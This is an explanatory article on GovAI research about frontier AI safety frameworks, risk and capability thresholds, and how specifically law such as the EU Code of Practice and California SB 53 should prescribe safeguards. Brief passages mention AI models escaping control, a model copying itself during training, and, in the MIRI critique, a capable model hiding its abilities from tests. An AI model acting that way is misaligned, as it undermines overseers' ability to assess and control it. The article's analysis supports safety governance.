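# GovAI researchers on risk thresholds and on how precisely to specify safeguards for frontier AI

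## What is a frontier safety framework, and what is disputed about its safeguards?

A frontier safety framework is a written policy in which an AI company explains how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The risks are mostly help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. A safeguard is any measure that reduces such a risk, such as software that watches for misuse, or security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model). METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).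 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September.

Companies write frontier safety frameworks for models they have not built yet. People disagree over how much to decide now about the safeguards a future model will need.

### GovAI and its papers

Several of the more detailed proposed answers come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it has been an independent non-profit since 2021.

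Three of its researchers matter most here. Jonas Schuett, who trained in law, now goes by Jonas Freund. GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page describes him as a Senior Research Fellow who leads the Risk Management Team and regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* page lists him as Director of Policy and Research and as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Leonie Koessler, who previously worked for the German government, studies the regulation and risk management of advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's undated *Leonie Koessler* page lists her as a predoctoral researcher there and a research scholar at GovAI. Freund and Anderljung have advised on or helped to draft the kind of arrangements they write about, which gives them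 inside knowledge but also some stake in the approach.

The main papers, in order:

- July 2023: Koessler and Schuett review risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries and ask which ones AI companies could borrow.
- June 2024: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies and regulators state how much risk is too much.
- July 2024: *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung, Koessler and others, asks how specific the law should be about safeguards.
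- September 2024: Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, offer seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading a framework from A to F.
- October 2024: Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a group that includes all three researchers, recommend safety cases: structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.
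- May 2025: a paper on third-party compliance reviews, with Schuett among its authors, considers how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework.

### The parts of a framework

Alaga and colleagues find four components in a typical framework. The components are easiest to follow with one risk in mind, such as a person with modest scientific training using a model to make a biological weapon.

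In risk identification, the company works out how its models could lead to that outcome and which abilities a model would need. Being able to talk a novice through failed laboratory steps might be enough, though giving general facts about viruses probably is not. In risk assessment, the company says how it will test for those abilities. It often tries to measure what someone could achieve only with the model's help, although Alaga and colleagues describe efforts to tie test results to real-world abilities as "still nascent". In risk mitigation, the company lists safeguards for each level of risk and promises to have them in place once tests show that a model has reached that level. This part usually also contains "red lines", points at which the company must pause until it has found a way to make the system safe. In risk governance, the company says how it will hold itself to these commitments,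 for example by monitoring compliance or telling outsiders what its tests found.

An "if-then commitment" links a developer's risk assessment to its mitigations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add enhanced security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

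Whether the "if" condition has been met is less clear in practice than on paper. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. None of them waited for proof that a model had the ability. This matters for the timing question because a company that has to act on ambiguous evidence needs to have worked out its response beforehand.

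Choosing the safeguards is hard too. Bengio and colleagues note that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking capabilities to it, and working out which safeguards are appropriate. So companies rely largely on their own judgement when they decide which safeguards a capability requires.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Frameworks spread through a voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors.

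When Alaga and colleagues wrote in September 2024, four companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding start-up Magic. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, adding Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then, up from sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index lists six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund last updated in March 2026, still gives the number of companies with frameworks as twelve.

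Not all twelve policies have the full if-then form. METR found deployment safeguards in all of them, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A policy with safeguards but no thresholds states what a company does, but not what would make it do more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that five leading developers had since published or updated fuller frameworks, though these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

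In addition to the pledge, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues define a threshold as a value, set in advance, above which additional safeguards become necessary. They describe three kinds, each with a different purpose: thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, and on the harm it is likely to cause.

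A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The Act classes a general-purpose model above that threshold as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because more computation only roughly predicts more capability, and capability only roughly predicts harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security, and would use other tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

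A capability threshold is a model ability at which additional safeguards become necessary, like the help for novices in the example above. Koessler and colleagues argue that these thresholds should be the key trigger for new safeguards, including fast responses such as a pause. Capabilities are more closely linked to harm than compute is, and companies can test for them more reliably than they can estimate risk. But the tests don't measure factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with identical skill in biology carry different risks if one is available to the public and the other only to a few vetted laboratories.

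A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. The paper gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. In theory this is the ideal test, since it concerns what people care about, but Koessler and colleagues call it immature because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping companies choose their capability thresholds, but not to determine any decision alone.

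These terms mean different things in different documents, which can mislead anyone comparing them. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were, on these definitions, capability thresholds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, asked companies to pre-specify "risk thresholds" and commit to specific mitigations at each. A company could have claimed to follow that advice without estimating the likelihood of harm.

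### Who specifies the safeguards, how exactly, and when

The demand to "specify the safeguards in advance" leaves three things open, so people who seem to disagree about it may be answering different questions.

One disputed question is who should specify the safeguards. A legislature could write them into a statute, a regulator could put them into guidance, a standards body could agree on them, or each company could choose its own. These actors can also split the work. Koessler and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a regulator requires companies to use risk thresholds but lets them set their own capability thresholds and decide how to reduce risk. They concede that the regulator then needs the expertise to check each company's risk estimates case by case, and may have to produce estimates of its own.

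People also disagree about how precisely the law should specify safeguards. For example, to prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, a requirement could state a result (such a service must be very unlikely to succeed), a type of measure (the company must restrict and log access to the weights), or a specific measure (two authorised employees must approve every transfer of the weights). This is a choice between principles, which state an aim and leave the means open, and rules, which prescribe or prohibit specific behaviour.

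The last is when: before any model has the dangerous capability, or after one does.

When a company commits to safeguards and how exactly it specifies them are separate choices. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework promised a tier of stronger protections, called ASL-4, for models more capable than its current ones, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined those protections. A company could instead wait until a capability appears and then specify every measure, down to the software. Objections to empty early promises therefore do not apply to all early promises, and the complaint that detailed lists go out of date does not count against committing early to a result.

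A company with a finished model and competitors close behind has strong reasons to judge its existing safeguards good enough, which is an argument for choosing safeguards early. However, nobody knows which safeguards will work best on models that do not exist yet, so an early list may commit companies to the wrong ones.

Koessler and colleagues make versions of both points in the same paper. They argue that setting a limit in advance guards against "motivated reasoning" about what level of risk is acceptable, and that limits on risk help to avoid "locking in premature safety measures". These arguments are compatible as long as companies fix the limit early and leave the means of meeting it open. But they also advise companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds for now, and describe these as triggers for safeguards that the company has already identified, which fixes at least some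 of the means early too. They do not settle how precisely a company should describe those safeguards, or for how many levels ahead.

### Where the authors address company frameworks

The GovAI papers cover regulation, the subject of *From Principles to Rules*, most fully. No equivalent paper exists for a company's own policy, so a reader has to piece together the researchers' view from several sources. Koessler and colleagues supply a method for linking safeguards to risk. Alaga and colleagues offer a rubric for judging whether there is good evidence that a framework would work if the company followed it, and whether outsiders can understand the commitments. But they list as a limitation that their criteria "do not offer specific guidance on what commitments would be desirable", so a company could not learn from the rubric how detailed its list of safeguards should be. The work on safety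 cases concerns the argument that a particular system is safe enough, and the work on compliance reviews takes the framework's commitments as given.

The later publications that GovAI lists for Freund and Anderljung mostly cover related subjects, such as outside audits and judging a model's risk relative to competitors. The commentary by Williams and Freund comes closest to directly addressing how precisely to specify safeguards. Anthropic's old framework set out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities. The February 2026 version covers only the next level, and Anthropic called specifying more than that "overly rigid". Williams and Freund report this change without giving a separate verdict on it. Elsewhere in the piece, they welcome Anthropic's new list of concrete near-term safety goals, partly because the old standards for advanced models were so thin, and they prefer honesty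 about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. The commentary is a blog post about one company, and GovAI notes that such posts represent their authors' own views.

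## How can a limit on acceptable risk help decide which safeguards are needed?

A company can use a limit on acceptable risk to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. If a model would push the risk above the limit, the safeguards must bring it back below, so a larger excess requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways of using such a limit, which they call direct and indirect.

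### Direct and indirect use

Other industries usually apply risk limits directly. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, the company estimates the risk and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again, and it goes ahead only once the estimate is below the limit. In the simplest version, the company can choose any safeguards that work. A stricter version could also require it to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further tests with outside evaluators.

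Indirect use starts earlier. Here the limit helps the company to set its capability thresholds:

1. The company sets the limit, for example on the chance of a biological attack.
2. It builds a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from a model's capabilities and other factors to harm.
3. It uses the map to find the capability at which risk would exceed the limit if the company added no safeguards. That becomes the capability threshold.
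4. It pairs the threshold with safeguards that, by its estimate, would bring the risk back under the limit.

After that, the company can test each new model for the capability without estimating the risk again. Koessler and colleagues found this use less common elsewhere. The one precedent they give is the US nuclear regulator's use of safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

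The second step is the hard one because nobody can map every route from a general-purpose model to harm, so the researchers suggest starting with a few key scenarios. They also note that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, because a dangerous capability does less harm if attackers cannot get hold of the model.

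Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and one below the lower limit requires no further action. The operator must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The scheme goes back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It keeps some pressure on operators to reduce risk further once they have met the upper limit, though critics call it vague and say it stifles innovation.

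### Limits in other industries

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion (10^-9) per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6.

The Dutch nuclear limit gets stricter as accidents get larger. For an accident that kills 10N people, the maximum probability is 10^-5/N^2 a year. That allows 10^-5 for ten deaths, 10^-7 for a hundred and 10^-9 for a thousand. Ten times as many deaths means a hundredth of the permitted probability, an inverse-square relationship that Koessler and colleagues loosely call exponential. If the limit fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, it would permit the same expected deaths per year for every size of accident. Because it falls faster than that,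 it permits fewer expected deaths from larger accidents, which reflects an extra aversion to disasters.

AI companies can't simply copy a limit from another industry, because existing limits vary widely. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000. A limit also depends on which dangers it covers. US launch regulators once applied a limit of 30 × 10^-6 to each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced those limits with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three together. Anyone setting a limit for AI would have to decide which harms count, over what period, and whether to include indirect effects. A period of 12 months would fit a company's planning, but it would leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

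Even so, *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds informed by what other industries tolerate. IAPS expects these to be stricter than Anthropic's thresholds at the time.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose a company decides that a model may cause at most 0.0001 extra successful biological attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years. It estimates that five groups a year attempt an attack, and that the model without safeguards would make each attempt 0.2 percentage points more likely to succeed. The model would cause 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, which is a hundred times the limit. So the safeguards must remove at least 99% of the extra help that attackers get from the model.

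The company could choose how to reach the 99%. It could train the model to refuse, monitor for misuse, restrict access to vetted users or combine all of these, provided it had evidence that the safeguards it chose were strong enough.

The same calculation yields a capability threshold. If the limit is divided among five attempts, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.002 percentage points, or one extra success in 50,000 attempts. No practical trial could detect an effect that small, so the company would have to pick a capability it can test for and argue that models without it stay under the limit.

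An error of a factor of ten in the estimate of uplift would change how much of the uplift safeguards must remove to meet the same limit. If the true figure is 0.02 percentage points, the model would cause 0.001 extra attacks a year and the safeguards need to remove only 90% of the uplift. If it is 2 percentage points, the model would cause 0.1 extra attacks a year and they need to remove 99.9%. These requirements could call for very different safeguards, and perhaps a different decision about whether to release the model.

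Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. They want companies to weigh risk estimates alongside capability tests, expert judgement and principles of safe design such as redundancy. A company might keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brought substantial benefits.

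### Where the estimates come from

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. Four would be useful in a calculation like the one above.

Causal mapping helps with the risk model. A group lists relevant events, draws arrows to show how they influence one another, and looks for feedback loops and events that many arrows pass through. The map might show that one dangerous capability makes another more likely, but it normally contains no probabilities.

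A company could use the Delphi technique to estimate quantities such as how many groups will attempt an attack. Experts answer separately and give their reasons. The organiser shares the answers without names, and the experts revise theirs, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts of quantities, this tends to be more accurate than averaging individual judgements or holding an unstructured discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy. It examined a 30-year forecast about the US mental health profession, in which participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. An unprecedented attack is harder to forecast than that, and Koessler and Schuett advise against taking the results at face value.

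Bow tie analysis maps safeguards on a diagram with the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The safeguards are placed along the lines between them. If the event is a model copying itself during training, one preventive safeguard is to keep the training computers off any outside network, and one reactive safeguard is software that detects copies. The diagram makes missing safeguards easy to see, but it shows each cause as a separate chain, so it is poorly suited to risks such as companies racing one another.

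A risk matrix ranks risks by likelihood and consequence, usually on scales of three to five levels. A company can attach rules to it, such as always acting on risks that score highest on both. The levels are only rankings, so two risks in the lowest category do not add up to one in the next. When likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, based largely on how good the existing safeguards are.

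Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 survey by Schuett and others of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society. In it, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that companies building artificial general intelligence should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one. These experts were agreeing that companies should assess risk, which a company can do without setting a limit.

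### Arguments for setting a limit

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. One is that a risk threshold directly concerns harm to society, while a compute or capability threshold may apply to harmless models. Another is that a company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can hold both to the same standard, though they concede that risk estimates alone would allow this. They also argue that a threshold makes it harder for a company to ignore its own risk estimates.

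The fourth argument is that setting a limit in advance makes motivated reasoning harder. A company that has set a limit of 0.0001 attacks a year cannot easily decide, once its model is finished, that 0.01 is acceptable. But motivated reasoning can still distort the risk estimate. In the invented example, staff who wanted to release the model with 90% effective safeguards would only have to persuade themselves that the uplift was 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.2. Still, outsiders can question a stated estimate more easily than a general sense that the risk seems tolerable.

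The last argument for limits is that they help avoid locking in safeguards too early. A regulator that lists required measures today may force companies to keep using them after better ones appear. If it sets only a limit on risk, companies have a reason to look for cheaper and more effective measures.

This works best for direct use, because indirect use fixes some safeguards in advance. Even then, a new safeguard can replace one of them if it also keeps the risk below the limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo co-written by Schuett, goes further towards fixing safeguards in advance. It proposes to group systems into tiers by expected harm and "specify in advance which mitigations and responses" apply to each.

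### Objections and replies

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend better methods and more data on near misses.

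A second objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to foresee or answer for. The GovAI researchers reply that courts face the same problem and deal with it by restricting which consequences count. A limit could cover only single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream developer could be held accountable.

The third is the incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the figures or require outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

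Finally, people disagree about how to value lives, future generations and caution. The most convincing of the four replies is that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly says that developers implicitly set a risk tolerance when they choose their safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is.

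### What a limit restrains if it only informs

Koessler and colleagues write that decision-makers may also consider whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon. Suppose a company estimates the risk at a hundred times its limit and expects a rival to release a similar model next week. If the limit only informs the decision, the company could still release its own model.

That weakens the argument about motivated reasoning, because although the company can no longer move the limit after the fact, it can still decide that something else matters more. How much the limit restrains the company then depends on what must happen when it is crossed. Having to get a regulator's permission is a real restraint, while having only to notify the company's own board, which faces the same competition, is a much weaker one. The paper offers both as possibilities but does not say which should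 be the minimum.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Some dangers, such as cyberattacks, existed before AI. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk from these dangers, which is the increase that an AI system causes over a baseline. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

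It is less clear what the baseline should be. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, with one that moves as new models come out. A moving baseline allows "risk creep". In the invented example, ten successive models could each stay within the limit by adding 0.00009 attacks a year to the risk left by the one before, but together they would add nine times the limit. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a company that keeps to one may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

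Companies have chosen different baselines. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before safeguards, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of companies' frameworks, found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

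Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines these clauses and considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Koessler and colleagues had already identified a danger in counting the models that competitors are expected to release, since each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

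### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limit, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than a company, which earns the revenue from a risky model while the public bears much of the harm. A regulator could also set one limit and one baseline for every company it oversees, which would ease the worry about laxer rivals, at least within its jurisdiction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation. Until AI regulators set similar limits, Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their own and start experimenting with them.

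### Adoption by 2026

Companies had mostly not set a limit on acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported in February 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied mostly on capability thresholds and often left out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice asks for to cover testing errors and safeguard failures. The Code allows a risk score such as "moderate" instead of a number.

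Researchers have made more progress, but in estimating risk, not in setting limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario without AI, using historical rates and expert feedback, then how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to nine kinds of attack, including phishing and espionage. Models like these could supply the uplift figure in the worked example, but someone would still have to choose the limit of 0.0001.

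A company can say how much risk it would accept before it can measure that risk well, so poor estimates are a weak reason for not stating a limit at all. The industry's case for waiting is that the estimates are not good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that aviation regulators have empirical data and understand well how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little history and may face kinds of failure nobody has seen. It calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues agree for now.

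In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) review five safety frameworks published between late 2023 and March 2025. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the three researchers speak for themselves, not for the institute. They object that the frameworks list foreseeable dangers without estimating the total risk, and that none includes a process for assigning probabilities. They accept that OpenAI's 2023 framework stated a tolerable level of risk by allowing the release of models it rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards, but only in qualitative terms.

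Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the total risk they expect to cause, how reliable their safeguards are and how much remaining risk they accept. One objection is that critics would call the numbers wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that they want the numbers published partly so that people can argue about them. This is hardest to do for dangers that nobody has thought of, because any figure would be little more than a guess.

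While risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues at GovAI rely on capability tests. Collman and colleagues object that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later draw out more and a capable model may hide its abilities. In their view, a company that cannot tell whether it needs safeguards that are 90% or 99.9% effective has a reason to stop.

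## How specific should the law be about required safeguards?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI law begin mostly with principles, that regulators watch closely how companies apply them, and that the law move towards rules as people learn what works. The paper illustrates the difference with speed laws. A ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it allows and a camera can check whether they obeyed. If the law instead tells people to drive at a reasonable speed, it sets a principle. Drivers then have to work out what is reasonable in fog or heavy traffic, and an official judges afterwards whether they got it right.

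### Certainty against adaptability

Rules make it clear what companies must do and are usually cheaper to enforce. A typical example is the US manual on laboratory biosafety, on which Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels. It lists containment measures for each level of biological danger, down to where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. But whoever writes a rule has to know which behaviour is safe and rewrite the rule when the technology changes. Companies may also satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose, or exploit loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road.

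A principle can work before anyone knows the best way to meet it. UK financial firms, for instance, must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business. The company has to find suitable measures itself. It probably knows the most about its own product, and it has a reason to look for better measures. But it also faces more uncertainty about what the law requires. Regulators have to decide case by case, which costs more and can lead to arbitrary treatment. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because the company partly decides what its own obligation means.

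### Eight questions for lawmakers

Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum and place each requirement on it separately, so one law can be vague about misuse filters and exact about incident reports. They also distinguish three levels of law: legislation, an agency's regulations, and voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level adds detail to the one above. For example, a statute might require developers to protect model weights, and a standard might specify how to encrypt them.

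Four questions determine how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk? If they understand it poorly, a detailed rule may miss the danger or impose pointless costs.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk? If not, a principle is usually better.
- How important is legal certainty? The more it matters, the stronger the case for rules, although a long list of technical rules can be as hard to follow as a principle.
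- Do companies' incentives match the public interest? If they do, companies can have more freedom. If they don't, the law should either prescribe behaviour or provide for close oversight.

Four more help to decide who should fill in the detail:

- Who has the expertise and information?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? Legislation is usually slowest, but standards bodies can be slow too when they need consensus.
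- Whose incentives fit the aim? Industry may dominate a standards body, while a regulator may care about accidents and ignore the cost to innovation.
- Can the higher body supervise the lower one, or take the job back?

### Results for nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure of the exact positions.

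| Practice | How specific for now | Who should fill in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | Companies, which know best how to draw out their models' abilities |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
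| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws particular to AI | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for AI |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Fairly specific where standards exist | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except on access for outside researchers | Governments for priorities; researchers for methods |
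| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for objectives; companies for techniques |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Mostly companies |

"Responsible capability scaling" is the UK government's term for having and following a frontier safety framework, so this row is the most relevant to whether the law should say which safeguards a capability requires. Schuett and colleagues give four reasons to keep the requirement abstract for now: many of the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, attempts to set capability thresholds are at an early stage, there are no best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree widely about which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities.

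An abstract law might require each developer to maintain a framework and describe its purpose and main parts in general terms. A specific one might set the capability thresholds itself and prescribe which tests to run and when. Schuett and colleagues think that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lack the expertise to set such detailed rules. Companies hold private information about their models and safeguards, and the details may need to change faster than public bodies can update them. The regulator's first job would therefore be to oversee the frameworks that companies write. Legislation could still be at least as specific as the commitments that companies made in Seoul.

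The fourth reason is the strongest argument against a statute that pairs capabilities with safeguards, but companies have no expert consensus to rely on either. An abstract law leaves the decision to them because they know more and can revise it faster, not because anyone has shown that they will choose well.

Reporting is different because governments already know roughly what information they need, and companies have reasons to withhold it, such as protecting intellectual property. Security falls in between. The right controls depend on the details of each company's systems, and attacks specific to AI are still uncertain, but security agencies have long experience defending against foreign states.

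For misuse, Schuett and colleagues propose that standards bodies set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and let developers choose the technique. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By 2024, research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required the older method could have kept companies using it. Setting an objective avoids this problem, but companies and regulators need an agreed way to measure robustness, or they will argue about whether a model has met the objective.

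Three recommendations follow from these results. First, policymakers should require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and write specific rules where they already can. Second, regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, which may require investigative powers and perhaps regulators based permanently in developers' offices. Third, governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. This regime would cover only frontier developers.

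### What lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

The EU AI Act states broad duties, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how companies can meet them. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways.

The Code's text on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets companies choose their safeguards against misuse. The safeguards must be "appropriate" and robust enough against attempts to defeat them. The Code gives input filters, refusal training and staged access as examples, but requires none of them. Companies do have to specify some things in advance. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and give a "high-level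 description" of the safeguards they would need for each tier. A company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria that it has set and justified itself.

On security, the Code lists controls such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of at least 256-bit strength and background checks on staff with access to the weights, but a company can replace any of them with another control that achieves the same stated objective. This is a useful compromise between a rule and a principle, because a company can follow the list if it wants certainty or depart from it if it has a better idea. The reporting rules are the most exact. A company must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

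This is close to the pattern Schuett and colleagues recommended a year earlier, but the Code is more detailed on evaluations. For example, it suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them. The resemblance is not independent support for their view, because Anderljung was a vice-chair. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs for the chapter, and he was in the group led by Marietje Schaake, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

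The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as a first tool of choice, and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

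California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about safeguards than the EU Code. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations, secure unreleased weights and use outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify what the thresholds or mitigations should be. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that writes "we may consider further safeguards" has promised very little that a court could enforce. Here too, the reporting duties are exact. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

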